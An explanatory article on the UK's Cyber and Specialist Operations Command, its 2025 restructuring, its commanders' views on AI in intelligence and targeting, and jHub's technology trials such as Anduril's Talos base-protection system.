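# UK Strategic Command, its jHub innovation unit and their work on military AI

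## What is the command, and what did the 2025 defence review change?

Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC) is the part of the British armed forces that runs what the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force share: military intelligence, special forces, cyber operations, medical services, officer education and the headquarters that directs operations abroad. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) set it up in 2012 as Joint Forces Command and renamed it Strategic Command in 2019. It took its present name on 1 September 2025, following the Strategic Defence Review, which the government published on 2 June that year. Armed forces already use AI to sift intelligence, find targets and defend networks, and in Britain the command is responsible for much of that work. It also houses jHub, a small unit that matches commercial technology to military users.

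### Why the services share a command

In August 2010 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, asked Lord Levene, a former head of defence procurement, to examine the MOD's structure and management. Levene's group reported in June 2011 and recommended a new joint command to manage certain capabilities that all three services use and to lead work on how they should fight together. One reason to pool capabilities such as intelligence, surgeons and secure communications is that every service needs them, but a service short of money tends to protect its own ships, tanks or aircraft first. A joint command is responsible for the shared capabilities and has no fleet of its own to protect.

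Levene recommended that this owner be a four-star officer, meaning a full general, admiral or air chief marshal, the same rank as the heads of the Navy, Army and RAF. The head of a four-star command can argue with the service chiefs over money and priorities as an equal. Levene also proposed moving the special forces directorate, the Defence Academy and the MOD's doctrine centre into the new command. The Permanent Joint Headquarters (PJHQ), which runs British operations overseas, would move there too, but for operations it would report directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces.

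Joint Forces Command began work in April 2012 and reached full operating capability a year later, with about 30,000 people. In July 2019 Penny Mordaunt, then Defence Secretary, announced that it would become Strategic Command, and the change took effect on 9 December. The command also took on a broader role, which included integrating operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

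### What it controls

By late 2025 the command had over 26,000 people, including service personnel, civil servants, contractors and academics. They worked at 130 sites, from the headquarters at Northwood, on the north-western edge of London, to the Falklands and the Indian Ocean. The table follows the command's own list of its parts in Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *About this blog*, as of December 2025.

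| Part of the command | What it does |
|---|---|
| Permanent Joint Headquarters | Commands joint operations and advises the MOD on them |
| Defence Intelligence | Provides strategic intelligence to the MOD and the forces |
| Directorate of Special Forces | Carries out high-risk operations at short notice |
| National Cyber Force | Disrupts and contests adversaries through cyberspace |
| Defence Medical Services | Provides medical care |
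| Defence Academy | Educates British and foreign officers and officials |
| Integrated Warfare Centre | Prepares military leaders for complex operations; includes jHub |
| Integrated Global Defence Network | Runs overseas bases and support, and arms control verification |

The National Cyber Force belongs only partly to the command. The government formed it in 2020 from staff of the MOD, the Secret Intelligence Service and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The foreign secretary and the defence secretary share accountability for it. Its offensive cyber operations therefore serve wider government aims as well as military ones.

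In its written statement to UK Parliament, *Defence Reform* (2025), the MOD placed CSOC under the Chief of the Defence Staff and the new Military Strategic Headquarters. The chief also commands the three services through this headquarters.

### Who was responsible for AI before the review

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) stated that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Head Office, the department's central staff, set AI policy and capability targets, while the services and other parts of the department pursued the kinds of AI most useful to them. Strategic Command was responsible for ensuring "strategic and operational integration across the warfighting domains", which in practice means making sure that what one service builds works with what the others have. Two specialist bodies were jointly responsible for keeping the department's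 AI work coherent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit wrote the policy framework for developing and using AI, and the Defence AI Centre dealt with research and technical questions.

In 2022, Defence Digital announced in *The Defence AI Centre* that the centre was operational. It was a partnership led by Defence Digital, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's procurement arm. Its staff were to promote AI across defence, give local teams common services and expertise, and build their own projects. In May 2022, teams showed one another their work, which included uncrewed ground vehicles and drones that could navigate more covertly towards a target.

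Defence Digital was the only one of those three parent organisations inside Strategic Command. The MOD created it in 2019 to run information technology for the whole department and the forces, with a budget of over £2 billion a year and about 2,400 staff. Through it, the command was involved in both the military's networks and its AI centre.

That link appears to have ended. Defence Digital is missing from the command's December 2025 list. In a written answer of October 2025, *Defence*, the defence minister Al Carns (2025) gave responsibility for a "digital backbone" to the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the MOD that buys equipment and delivers much of its technology. He left CSOC responsible for protecting networks, platforms and infrastructure. The backbone consists of the shared data, networks and technical standards on which military software depends. It was also the common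 theme of the previous year's work that Defence Digital described in *Building on the progress of the past year and moving forward* (2026). Defence Digital therefore almost certainly now works for the armaments group, though this is an inference from their responsibilities, not from a notice of transfer.

It is less clear where the Defence AI Centre now sits. It appears in neither the MOD's July 2025 statement to UK Parliament nor CSOC's list. Two of its original parent organisations do work that now falls to the armaments group, so the centre may well have moved there too. If so, the command no longer helps run the body that gives the rest of defence technical help with AI, and now mainly uses AI and advises on what the forces need from it.

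### The new name

The MOD announced the renaming on 1 July 2025, the same day it set up UK Defence Innovation, which brings its separate innovation units together. Officials said the new name reflected the command's changed role after the review, above all its leadership in cyberspace. They cited more than 90,000 "sub-threshold" attacks (hostile acts short of open conflict) on military networks in two years. The name took effect on 1 September, when the MOD's *Cyber & Specialist Operations Command* said the department had "reshaped" the command.

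The July statement announced only that Strategic Command was being renamed CSOC. *When StratCom meets JFC*, a Forces News report, wrongly described CSOC as "the amalgamation of Strategic Command and Joint Forces Command". Those were two names for one organisation, and the name Strategic Command had replaced Joint Forces Command in December 2019. Forces News also wrote that CSOC "effectively becomes the military's fourth service", but the MOD calls it the fourth military command, and it draws its uniformed people from the three existing services. Its four-star status was not new in 2025, since Levene had asked for that from the start.

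The Permanent Joint Headquarters stayed in the command. The MOD named it among CSOC's responsibilities in July, and the command still listed it in December. A post on the new command's first 100 days (Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, 2025) credited the headquarters with overseeing and planning that year's carrier strike group deployment.

### The Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force

The largest change the review proposed for the command was a new body to bring together cyber operations and electromagnetic warfare. Electromagnetic warfare is the contest over radio signals, such as jamming the link between a drone and its pilot or feeding false positions to a ship. Russian forces in Ukraine have used it together with hacking to blind Ukrainian commanders and throw precision weapons off course. British expertise was spread across separate units in the Army, the Navy, Space Command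 and the Air and Space Warfare Centre, according to Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025).

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) first announced this body as a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, but set it up as the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force. Carns described it as a two-star (major general or air vice-marshal level) organisation within CSOC. According to *Strategic Defence Review* (Pollard, 2026), a minister's written answer on the review's progress, the MOD established the force on time in November 2025, and it was "up and running" by April 2026.

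The new body's job on paper is to coordinate. The review called for a hub that would "cohere" cyber activity without executing it, as SecurityWeek reported, and that would set strategy for the electromagnetic spectrum in line with NATO's. The National Cyber Force still conducts offensive operations. Carolyn Swinney, a serving RAF officer, gives the fullest account of the change in her chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with funding from the National Cyber Force. Swinney writes that people outside the military chain of command have partly set the force's priorities because it answers to two secretaries of state. The new body now sets the force's defence priorities on behalf of the Chief of the Defence Staff.

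Swinney finds two reasons for the arrangement. A single authority can combine effects that would otherwise need negotiation between services, and a body at command level gives cyber and electromagnetic warfare political and budgetary representation comparable to that of land, sea and air. The second benefit is limited because a two-star officer ranks two grades below the service chiefs. CSOC's commander will therefore represent cyber and electromagnetic warfare in the most important arguments, while also representing special forces, hospitals and overseas bases.

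A year after its launch, the force was searching for intruders overseas as well as coordinating. Its commander, Major General Mike Fayers, told *The Times* that it was sending people to countries in Europe and Asia to look for intruders before they reached British military systems. *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals in real world* (Woollacott, 2026) reported his comments on 10 November. These "hunt forces" deploy only with the host country's agreement and look for both state hackers and criminals. They aim to stop attacks early, in the places where attackers prepare. The whole force had more than 700 military personnel and civil servants.

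Most cyber work needs no travel, but in Forces News' *Hunting hackers*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute gave practical reasons for sending teams abroad. Many foreign military systems have no connection to the internet, so a visiting team can examine them without anyone having to move sensitive data, and working side by side builds trust. Tim Stevens of King's College London speculated that the teams might also be combining cyber work with jamming, which has to happen at short range.

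Hunting is plainly an operation, which seems to conflict with a remit to coordinate operations rather than execute them. Chatham House's narrower wording resolves most of this conflict, because it rules out only executing *offensive* cyber operations, and Fayers describes the hunts as defensive. He said the work is urgent because attackers now use AI to exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders who once had a few days to respond have "double-digit minutes". So far, the evidence for the deployments is the commander's own description of them.

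### The Military Intelligence Services

On 12 December 2025 ministers launched the Military Intelligence Services at Wyton in Cambridgeshire, the site of a large centre where British analysts work with material from the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It takes in intelligence units from the Navy, the Army, the RAF, UK Space Command and PJHQ. The Chief of Defence Intelligence leads it under CSOC's command. In *UK launches new Military Intelligence Services as hostile threats surge*, the Ministry of Defence described the aim as faster and clearer warning, from data that all the services collect and can use in real time.

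Its duties cover collecting and assessing intelligence, targeting, and counter-intelligence. A Defence Counter-Intelligence Unit began work on the same day, after a year in which hostile intelligence activity against the MOD rose by more than half. The Strategic Defence Review had called for the unit by November, so it started a month late. The UK Defence Journal reported that the minister Louise Sandher-Jones told Parliament the unit used "existing resources".

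Public evidence about the services since then is mostly about their organisation, with little about their results. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence's next top intelligence officer appointed*, from February 2026, the outgoing chief, Adrian Bird, spoke of "completing the transformation" as a task for his successor, Major General Matthew Jones, who was to take over that summer. So the launch had put the units under one leader before the reform was finished.

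### The Digital Warfighter Group

The last of the new bodies, the Digital Warfighter Group (sometimes called the Digital Warfighting Group), may not exist yet. It is meant to send digital specialists on operations alongside conventional troops, so that they can apply software and data to problems where they arise. In *Armed Forces*, a written answer of 20 October 2025 (Carns, 2025), the minister described the design work as mature and gave July 2026 as the date for an initial capability. The group's costs had gone into the Defence Investment Plan, the MOD's spending plan, and he said it would meet the date only "if funded and resourced". The MOD published the plan on 30 June 2026, but it is unclear whether the group has since started work.

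### Was it more than a new name?

The command's staff said in their 100-day post that the transition was "more than just a change of name", but several of their examples do little to support this. Medics had a new translation app, the Defence Academy had admitted a Ukrainian officer to its staff course, and PJHQ was overseeing a naval deployment. The same bodies could have done these things as parts of Strategic Command, and had long done similar work there.

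The Strategist's *Britain brings together cyber and EW. Australia, take note* (2025), published on 17 July on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, found that the change "doesn't reflect much restructuring" but was a significant sign of priorities. That is hard to reconcile with the article's previous sentence, which describes the renaming as "marking deep organisational and doctrinal transformation". The more modest description fits the facts of that July better, because ministers had changed the command's title while its headquarters, rank, commander and main parts stayed the same.

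The later changes were more substantial. The Military Intelligence Services are the strongest example of a real reorganisation, because units that had belonged to the separate services now answer to a single chief inside CSOC. The cyber force is also new, but its 700 people make up under 3 per cent of the command's total. The command also appears to have lost Defence Digital. The MOD's word "reshaped" is therefore fair for the year as a whole, but too strong for what happened on 1 September.

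In the summer of 2025, Chatham House said the cyber body would need sustained funding, skilled recruits who stay, and cooperation between agencies and services with different habits if it was to be more than "a symbolic gesture". An analyst at Spain's Elcano Royal Institute was more doubtful, writing in *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* that the plan left questions about cyber warfare unanswered.

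Little has been published about funding, and what there is does not suggest that money is plentiful. One new unit had to use existing resources, and another had to wait for the investment plan. Recruitment has begun on a small scale. The Ministry of Defence sent the first graduates of a fast-track cyber entry scheme to the new force. There were 26 of them, according to the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command post, which also mentions a plan to expand a student bursary programme to 500 places. For comparison, Swinney cites an American count of 61,000 military cyber operators, of whom 14,542 worked under US Cyber Command and the rest served the individual services. The British figure of 700 presumably leaves out the National Cyber Force and the specialists who remain with the Navy, Army and RAF, so the two countries' totals are not directly comparable. They still show why Britain can hardly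 copy the American practice of keeping large cyber staffs both centrally and in each service.

Cooperation is the condition that worries Swinney most. In the chapter for MacColl and colleagues, Swinney argues that the main obstacle is culture, because people who transfer into a joint body bring their old service's assumptions about risk and success, and the National Cyber Force had formed its own habits years before the new body existed. Swinney cites UK Space Command as a warning. The MOD conceived it in 2021 as a joint organisation, but nearly 70 per cent of its staff came from the RAF. It gave them their own badges and belts, and the rest of defence still tends to treat space as a support service for others.

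## Who has led the command, and what have they said and done about AI?

Six officers have led the command, four of them from the Army. The first, Air Chief Marshal Sir Stuart Peach, took the post a few months before the command began work.

| Commander | Service | In post |
|---|---|---|
| Air Chief Marshal Sir Stuart Peach | Royal Air Force | December 2011 to April 2013 |
| General Sir Richard Barrons | Army | April 2013 to April 2016 |
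| General Sir Christopher Deverell | Army | April 2016 to May 2019 |
| General Sir Patrick Sanders | Army | May 2019 to May 2022 |
| General Sir Jim Hockenhull | Army | May 2022 to March 2026 |
| General Sir Rob Magowan | Royal Marines | Since March 2026 |

The last two commanders matter most for AI. Hockenhull spent almost four years arguing that British forces had to handle more data and decide faster, and Magowan now has to deliver working systems that let them do both. Magowan's deputy, Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, has given the clearest statement of what the command wants from AI.

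### Hockenhull and public data

Hockenhull joined the Army's Intelligence Corps in 1986 and was Chief of Defence Intelligence from December 2018 until he took over the command. His interest in AI grew out of his earlier interest in open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from material anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images and social media posts. In September 2019, at the London arms fair DSEI, he called publicly available data "the future backbone of situational awareness", according to Strategic Study India's *UK Chief of Defence Intelligence looks to OSINT* (2019).

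Hockenhull drew his main evidence from the war in Ukraine. In a late 2022 talk, *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*, he recalled that shortly before the invasion, Russia announced its troops were moving away from the border. People using public images soon showed that the troops were still there and moving into better positions to attack. Once the war began, Ukrainian civilians used chatbots to report where they had seen Russian units, so analysts could compare many accounts instead of having to judge a single one. Ukrainian forces combined AI with commercial software to act on such information more quickly.

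He acknowledged the limits of public sources. As an analyst, he had worked with too few pieces of a jigsaw and no picture on the box. Public sources supplied an almost endless number of pieces, but people could assemble them into an almost endless number of pictures. He found these sources good for establishing what was happening, where and when, but much less useful for working out why or what would come next, for which he still wanted secret intelligence.

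Hockenhull guessed that open sources contributed about 20 per cent of the work of British defence intelligence, and he wanted to reverse the proportion. Analysts would build their basic picture from public data and use secret intelligence to correct and deepen it. Nobody could read that much material unaided, so defence would have to work out how much of the reading and analysis to automate. At this stage he wanted machines mainly to help people read.

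In the talk, he wanted officials to worry more about the consequences of moving too slowly than about "making sure we always comply with legislative policy". He was talking about the use of public data, not weapons, and may have meant only that officials were too cautious. Taken literally, though, he was putting speed ahead of the rules, which is harder to defend.

*Open-Source Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, published by the Israeli institute INSS, took the talk as a commitment to change how British intelligence worked, and drew recommendations from it for Israel. The change has been slow. In June 2026 the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, still described the command's intelligence analysts as "bottlenecked by legacy processes and tools", and said defence should already have been using AI to combine its intelligence (*Chief of Defence Staff Speech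 at London Tech Week*, 2026).

### From reading data to fighting with it

In September 2025, days after the command took its new name, Hockenhull told the DSEI arms fair that drones, AI and autonomy were "no longer emerging technologies" and were already being used in combat (Hockenhull, 2025, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull’s DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*). He said British forces therefore had to make far more decisions, far faster. They would do this through the Digital Targeting Web, a planned set of linked digital services connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons, in which AI would help to combine intelligence with targeting data.

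In his view, becoming faster would count for little if adversaries were faster still. He mentioned the ethics of AI only once, as a subject academics were exploring, and did not discuss how much of a decision a person should still make.

Hockenhull had given a more qualified account of uncrewed weapons in an earlier speech, *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain* (February 2024). He described a front line in Ukraine with roughly one major Russian jamming system every ten kilometres, and cited research suggesting that 10,000 drones a month were failing in those conditions. He concluded that uncrewed systems are worthless without protection from jamming. Autonomous weapons may well be in the fight, but their usefulness depends heavily on the electronic work that the command also leads.

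### What Hockenhull decided

As Chief of Defence Intelligence, before he took over the command, Hockenhull proposed publishing what Britain knew of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine, including a map of the routes its forces would take. This was the decision most clearly his own. In an interview for The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*, he said the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, was the only person who agreed. The first release came out on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. Hockenhull's organisation then set up a team to work out which secrets it could publish without exposing their sources.

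He also describes himself as one of the architects of the National Cyber Force. As commander he pressed for money for targeting, which the Defence Investment Plan later provided. He told The Record that he and his team were among the "proponents" of that spending, though the decision was up to ministers.

Hockenhull's influence is easier to follow in recruitment. In the February 2024 speech he said Britain was losing the battle for digital talent. He proposed letting recruits do their cyber training first and choose a service afterwards, with pay based on skill instead of rank. The fast-track cyber entry scheme produced its first graduates in November 2025. The command reported 26 people in the group, but Hockenhull later said there were about 40, of whom one dropped out, so he may have been counting more people than the command did.

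These steps dealt with the data, money and skilled people that AI systems need, and none was a decision to field a particular system. Much of the evidence for Hockenhull's part in them is his own account.

He handed over the command in March 2026 and left the Army in June. In the interview that summer he named no new employer. He wanted to help build a coalition, inside and outside government, that would explain the threats facing Britain over several years. He argued that the state keeps most of its evidence secret and so asks people to pay for defence largely on trust.

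### Magowan and cyber operations

Magowan studied chemistry before joining the Royal Marines in 1989. According to the Ministry of Defence biography *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan KCB CBE*, he led the marines' information exploitation group in Helmand in 2006, was a deputy head in Defence Intelligence from 2009 and took charge of the Joint Forces Intelligence Group in 2015. He was deputy commander of Strategic Command from January 2020 until 2022. He then spent nearly four years at the MOD's head office, first on military capability and later on force development, which means deciding what the armed forces will need.

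Magowan's background suits the job because he had run intelligence units and dealt with the equipment plans in which data projects compete with ships and tanks. In the Ministry of Defence's December 2025 announcement, *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan appointed new Commander*, he said he had never known "such an acute threat" in his career, but he did not mention AI.

In 2026 Magowan appeared in the opening session of CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, with Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The holders of their posts jointly oversee the National Cyber Force. A machine-written review, Conference Intel's *Opening Plenary* (2026), lists the main themes as lessons from Ukraine about the electromagnetic spectrum, the Digital Targeting Web, data as "vital ground", and local rather than universal dominance. Vital ground is the military term for terrain that a force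 must not lose. On that reading, Magowan and Keast-Butler wanted commanders to protect their data as they would a bridge or a hill, and to seek control of networks where a particular operation requires it. The review does not make clear who said what, so it is weak evidence of Magowan's own views.

In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik ran the headline *UK Military Admits Carrying Out Cyberattacks Against Russia* (2026). According to the milder summary beneath it, Magowan had acknowledged that British forces conduct operations in cyberspace against Russia, China, Iran and other countries. Such operations can be attacks, but they can also be spying or disruption that damages nothing. The milder version is plausible and adds little to what Hockenhull said in 2024, that British cyber operators, both offensive and defensive, were in daily contact with adversaries.

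In neither account does Magowan say how far AI should take part in military decisions. His deputy has been more direct.

### Marshall's case for machine speed

Marshall has a law degree and joined the RAF as a navigator in 1994. In 2019 she directed coalition air operations over Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and the seas around Arabia. She became deputy commander on 28 November 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *Air Marshal Suraya Marshall CBE* lists overseeing the Digital Targeting Web and the Digital Warfighter Group among her duties, so she is responsible for some of the projects that her argument supports.

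Marshall (2026) gave her *Keynote address* to a military symposium on 25 March. Late in the speech, she argued for AI on the grounds that drones, satellites, acoustic and electronic sensors and public sources produce more data than any person can take in, and concluded that help from machines is "non-discretionary". This is hard to dispute if the armed forces mean to use most of what they collect. The quantity of data is a reason to let software sort information, but it does not by itself justify letting software recommend what to attack.

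Marshall then said AI would change warfare "not by replacing human command, but by accelerating military functions", including intelligence, planning, logistics, targeting and decision support. She said work that takes days or hours would take minutes or seconds, and commanders could act before the enemy did.

This is the weakest step, because the functions on her list are so different. Faster logistics does not affect a commander's authority, but targeting and decision support come much closer to command. If software examines a thousand possible targets and shows an officer five, it has made most of the selection, even though the officer gives the order. Marshall did not explain how command would stay human in that case.

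Marshall then said that such speed causes its own problems. Decisions would have to be "decentralised and taken at the edge", which means by more junior people close to the fighting. This makes sense, because finding a target in seconds is of little use if a distant headquarters needs an hour to approve the strike. But a junior officer usually has fewer advisers and knows less about the wider campaign. Marshall also said she could only imagine how much computing power the targeting then under way in Iran required.

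Marshall drew two other lessons from Ukraine that make the junior officer's position harder. Forces there retrain their targeting software within days or even hours, sometimes in the middle of a mission. She rightly admired this, but it means an officer may have to trust a program that has changed since they last used it. She also warned that enemies attack data links, command posts and cloud services from the start, so the people making decisions in the field may have lost contact with both their headquarters and the computers meant to help them.

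### Does speed leave room for judgement?

In some tasks, such as intelligence work, faster machines can give people more time to think. Knighton said AI was cutting the time the command's intelligence services needed to identify and respond to something from weeks to hours. An analyst who has a first answer by the afternoon can spend the next day trying to prove it wrong. But Knighton gave no figures for accuracy, and he described the forces' use of AI overall as small-scale and partly experimental.

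Lieutenant General Matthew Jones has run that intelligence work since July 2026. He joined the Intelligence Corps in 1998, according to DGI's *Major General Matthew Jones*, and now leads nearly 4,000 people. In *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, Jones (2026) listed an "exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks" among the threats. He described his organisation's task as finding the signal in the noise, and said it could reduce uncertainty but not predict the future. That fits Marshall's first step well, since she most plausibly needs machines to sort signal from noise. His point about prediction also echoes Hockenhull's warning that more information does not show an analyst what an enemy will do next.

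Knighton wants to replace operational planning by "people enabled by technology" with planning by "technology enabled by people". The first trials, at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, are to use several AI agents working together. If planning changes in this way, staff officers will mostly check and correct plans they did not write. They can still exercise judgement, but only if they have time to find the faults.

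Knighton also made the best published case for speed in targeting. Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before the invasion, which helped deny Russia control of the air. He suggested that a tool like the one American forces were using in Iran might have let Russia find those defences again and destroy them, perhaps changing the course of the war. He said Anthropic's Claude was central to the American planning. Delay can do harm in war, and slow decisions are not necessarily wise. In his view, AI can also remove many of the biases that distort human decisions.

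Knighton promised that people, not machines, would remain accountable for decisions, above all decisions to use lethal force. But accountability does not ensure careful judgement, since a commander can be fully accountable for a strike after looking at the evidence for ten seconds. Knighton did not address the risk that a hurried person accepts the machine's output without question, which would replace one bias with another.

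Critics made the opposite case in April, before Knighton spoke, in WiredGov's commentary *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026). It argued that much of the public debate about AI in Iran rested on misunderstanding and hid a more serious question about how quickly armed forces were giving up deliberation for speed. It cited claims that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, which people could not have achieved alone. Many teams can work at once and planners may choose targets weeks ahead, so the average does not prove that nobody thought about each strike, but anyone reviewing the targets one after another would have had little time for each.

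The critics have the stronger point about attacks that a force chooses to make. AI could save an hour of analysis, which the commander could then spend weighing doubts about the attack. But Marshall, Hockenhull and Knighton each measure success by acting faster than the enemy, which gives commanders a reason not to use the hour that way. Someone would have to set aside time for judgement, and none of the three says in their speeches who would do so or when.

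Hockenhull has been more candid than his former colleagues about defence against an incoming attack. He told The Record that an officer might have to act on another country's information, even when the action could kill someone. If a missile is already on its way, "there may be no time for a second check". He said Britain accepts this with a few close partners and will have to accept it on a much larger scale. In such cases people have to decide beforehand whose data to trust and what a system may fire at.

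## How did jHub choose and test technology, and what became of it?

General Sir Christopher Deverell set up jHub in September 2017, while he led the command, because he thought the forces were slow to adopt digital technology. Deverell (2020), in *Can the owners of stage coaches build railways?*, blamed excessive caution about risk, which made the buying system slower, and very likely more expensive, than it needed to be. jHub was meant to get round that system by acting as a broker. It found companies whose products were almost ready, introduced them to people in the forces who had a matching problem, and paid for a trial.

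Early on, jHub (2018) listed AI as one of its six areas of interest, along with autonomy, data analytics, simulation, behavioural sciences and blockchain. It also said it did no scientific research of its own.

A technology readiness level (TRL) rates how close a technology is to everyday use, from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real conditions. jHub wanted products with high TRLs, particularly dual-use ones, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *About us*, the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), another MOD body, concentrated on less mature ideas. Choosing mature products helped jHub move quickly, but it also mostly limited the AI it could offer the forces to what companies had already built.

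### A small team in a shared office

The command's property staff offered Deverell vacant military premises, but he chose a shared office building at Aldgate East, in London, where jHub worked alongside 160 start-ups. jHub had fewer than ten full-time staff. Over the first two years, the rest of the command also lent it 52 people, who spent a fifth of their time on projects that interested them. A company could therefore show its product to potential users, and change it in response to their feedback, without going through a purchasing department.

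jHub called its project managers "innovation scouts", and they did not need to be technical experts. One of them, Mikey Hayes, had trained as an engineer in the MOD's procurement arm but worked with people who had studied English, history and geology, as Hayes explained in Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *We Are Strategic Command with Mikey Hayes* (2024). Middleton (2020), in *The jHub. Who?*, described joining the team as a trainee RAF pilot who was waiting for the next stage of flying training.

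Hayes said a scout had to be "somewhat emotionally attached" to a project, because otherwise they would probably cancel it early. Such commitment may well be necessary to get anything new through a large department, but it does little to qualify a scout to judge whether the product is good. The people who checked the scout's work were therefore important.

### From first pitch to pilot

Most projects began with a user's problem, and a scout then looked for a solution. Others began with a change the organisation wanted to make, or with a product that a scout thought the forces could use in a new way.

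Deverell had wanted to go further and abandon the "requirement", the formal statement of need that the MOD normally writes before it looks for a supplier. Writing one takes a long time, and users tend to ask for a better version of what they already have. In jHub's later, less radical account of its methods, the team works with users to refine their requirement before choosing how to buy.

In the first stage, rapid evaluation, a scout checked whether a product suited a problem. The scout then pitched the idea to colleagues using a "mission model canvas", a short plan showing who would benefit and what the project would need. If they liked it, jHub assigned specialists in contracts, finance, security and integration to help.

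The second stage, opportunity assessment, covered whether users wanted the product, whether it was technically feasible, and whether it made sense as a business proposition. An internal panel decided, and a non-executive director checked that the panel had followed the process.

Once this panel approved a proposal, the money was available immediately. Teams elsewhere in the MOD usually needed further layers of approval, but jHub had delegated authority, meaning advance permission to spend up to a set limit. The size of that limit is unclear. jHub still had to follow procurement law by running a competition, using an existing framework contract or justifying going to a single company.

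The pilot came third and usually lasted one to six months. Users tried the product while the supplier altered it, and jHub collected measurements and opinions to help the MOD decide whether to buy it. The unit aimed to start a pilot within 30 working days of finding that a project had promise. Deverell said that, up to the time he left in 2019, pilots started on average nine weeks, or about 45 working days, after the opportunity assessment. He called this "warp speed by MOD standards", although it was 50% longer than the target.

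After a successful pilot, jHub asked the command's Innovation Board, later called the Innovation Sub-Committee, for money to keep the product. The command's senior officers sat on the board, and the commander chaired it. In 2018 it met every three months, or sooner if necessary. A scout quoted by jHub (2022) described the aim as bringing the product in "as a core capability", which means making it part of the command's normal equipment and budget. The committee's approval did not count as success until users had the product.

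That was a sensible test for a department prone to drawn-out studies, but it only measured delivery, so a product could pass and be unused a year later.

### The Anduril trial

The AI project with the fullest public record is Talos, which aimed to protect military bases. Hayes, who worked on it, called it one of jHub's biggest and longest projects, so it was not typical. The record includes jHub's reasons for choosing Anduril, an American defence technology company, as the supplier for the project's second phase, but not the first pitch or the panel's assessment.

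jHub gave those reasons in the Ministry of Defence's *Project Talos Phase II* (2021), a notice that it intended to award Anduril a £3.8 million contract without a competition. Established defence firms were working on similar control software, but theirs had a lower TRL. No other company offered both the software and a set of autonomous sensors designed to work with it, and jHub thought none was likely to match the whole package within five years.

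The opportunity assessment existed to examine arguments like these. The notice then compared the technology's possible effect on war to that of flight and wireless communication. This was an ambitious comparison for a perimeter security system, but jHub added the condition that the system had to work, which the trial was meant to test.

The system linked sentry towers, ground sensors and drones through Anduril's Lattice software. According to *UK MOD awards £3.8-million contract for advanced base protection system* (Valpolini, 2021), it detected, classified and tracked possible threats on the ground or in the air by itself. It then alerted the guards and offered them options, but they chose the response. General Sir Patrick Sanders, the commander at the time, said it would identify threats "in nanoseconds". He probably did not mean this literally, because a camera takes far longer than that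 to capture one picture.

The MOD rented the equipment instead of buying it. It committed to one year with an option for a second, according to Scott's *UK Strategic Command explores AI-based force protection under Project TALOS*. Paul Hollingshead of Anduril told Breaking Defense, in *UK Signs Up For Anduril AI Base Defense Technology*, that the subscription meant the company had to keep improving the system to keep the customer. He also said the equipment would go live on an operational base during the contract. By January 2022 the MOD had ordered more hardware, which raised the contract's value to £4.2 million, according to the Ministry of Defence's *701579389 Project Talos II* (2022).

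Very little is public about what the trial found. A press release reprinted in UAS Vision's *Anduril Industries Gets UK MoD £17M Force Protection Technology Contract* said the earlier work had established "an understanding" of the towers and their usefulness at active RAF bases, and had introduced several layers of protection at MOD sites. There appear to be no public figures on how many intruders the AI missed, how often it raised a false alarm or whether guards with the system did better than guards without it. There also appears to be no independent assessment.

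In 2023 the MOD announced a third phase, a 31-month contract worth £17 million that could rise to £24 million, according to Shephard Media's *UK awards $20 million contract to Anduril for advanced force protection solutions*. Officials still described this phase as experimenting with technology that might inform future equipment.

In its contract record, however, the Ministry of Defence (2024) described Talos as protecting RAF Akrotiri and other British sites in Cyprus with layers of sensors and "effectors", the military term for whatever acts against a threat. The record lists a £6.3 million contract with Anduril, running from October 2023 to 31 March 2026. This contract may cover only one order under the larger deal, but the record doesn't explain why their values differ by more than £10 million.

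So Talos passed jHub's own test, because people guarding real bases were using it. Repeated renewal suggests that they found it useful, though a base commander might also renew a contract to avoid losing the cover it provides. It is less certain whether Talos became a permanent capability. The MOD had rented it for over four years, but there is no public record of the ministry buying it outright or announcing the end of the experiment. It is also unclear what has guarded the sites since March 2026.

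### Other work with data and AI

jHub's best-known data project had nothing to do with weapons. In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it was working on Project OASIS for NHSX, the unit then responsible for digital technology in England's health service. Members of the public were recording their symptoms on several independent apps and websites, and the health service wanted to use the results to see where the virus was spreading.

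jHub stood between the two, much as it did between companies and soldiers. It worked with the app makers on meeting NHS standards, received their data and removed anything that might identify a person, including free text. It also deleted errors and duplicates before passing the rest on. NHS England's *Project OASIS* named eight participating apps and said the project neither asked for nor received names or precise locations. A scout from jHub's medical team, quoted by jHub, called symptom tracking "a forecasting super power". The project itself was careful data cleaning, with no AI in the published description, and it is unclear how much it influenced decisions about the pandemic.

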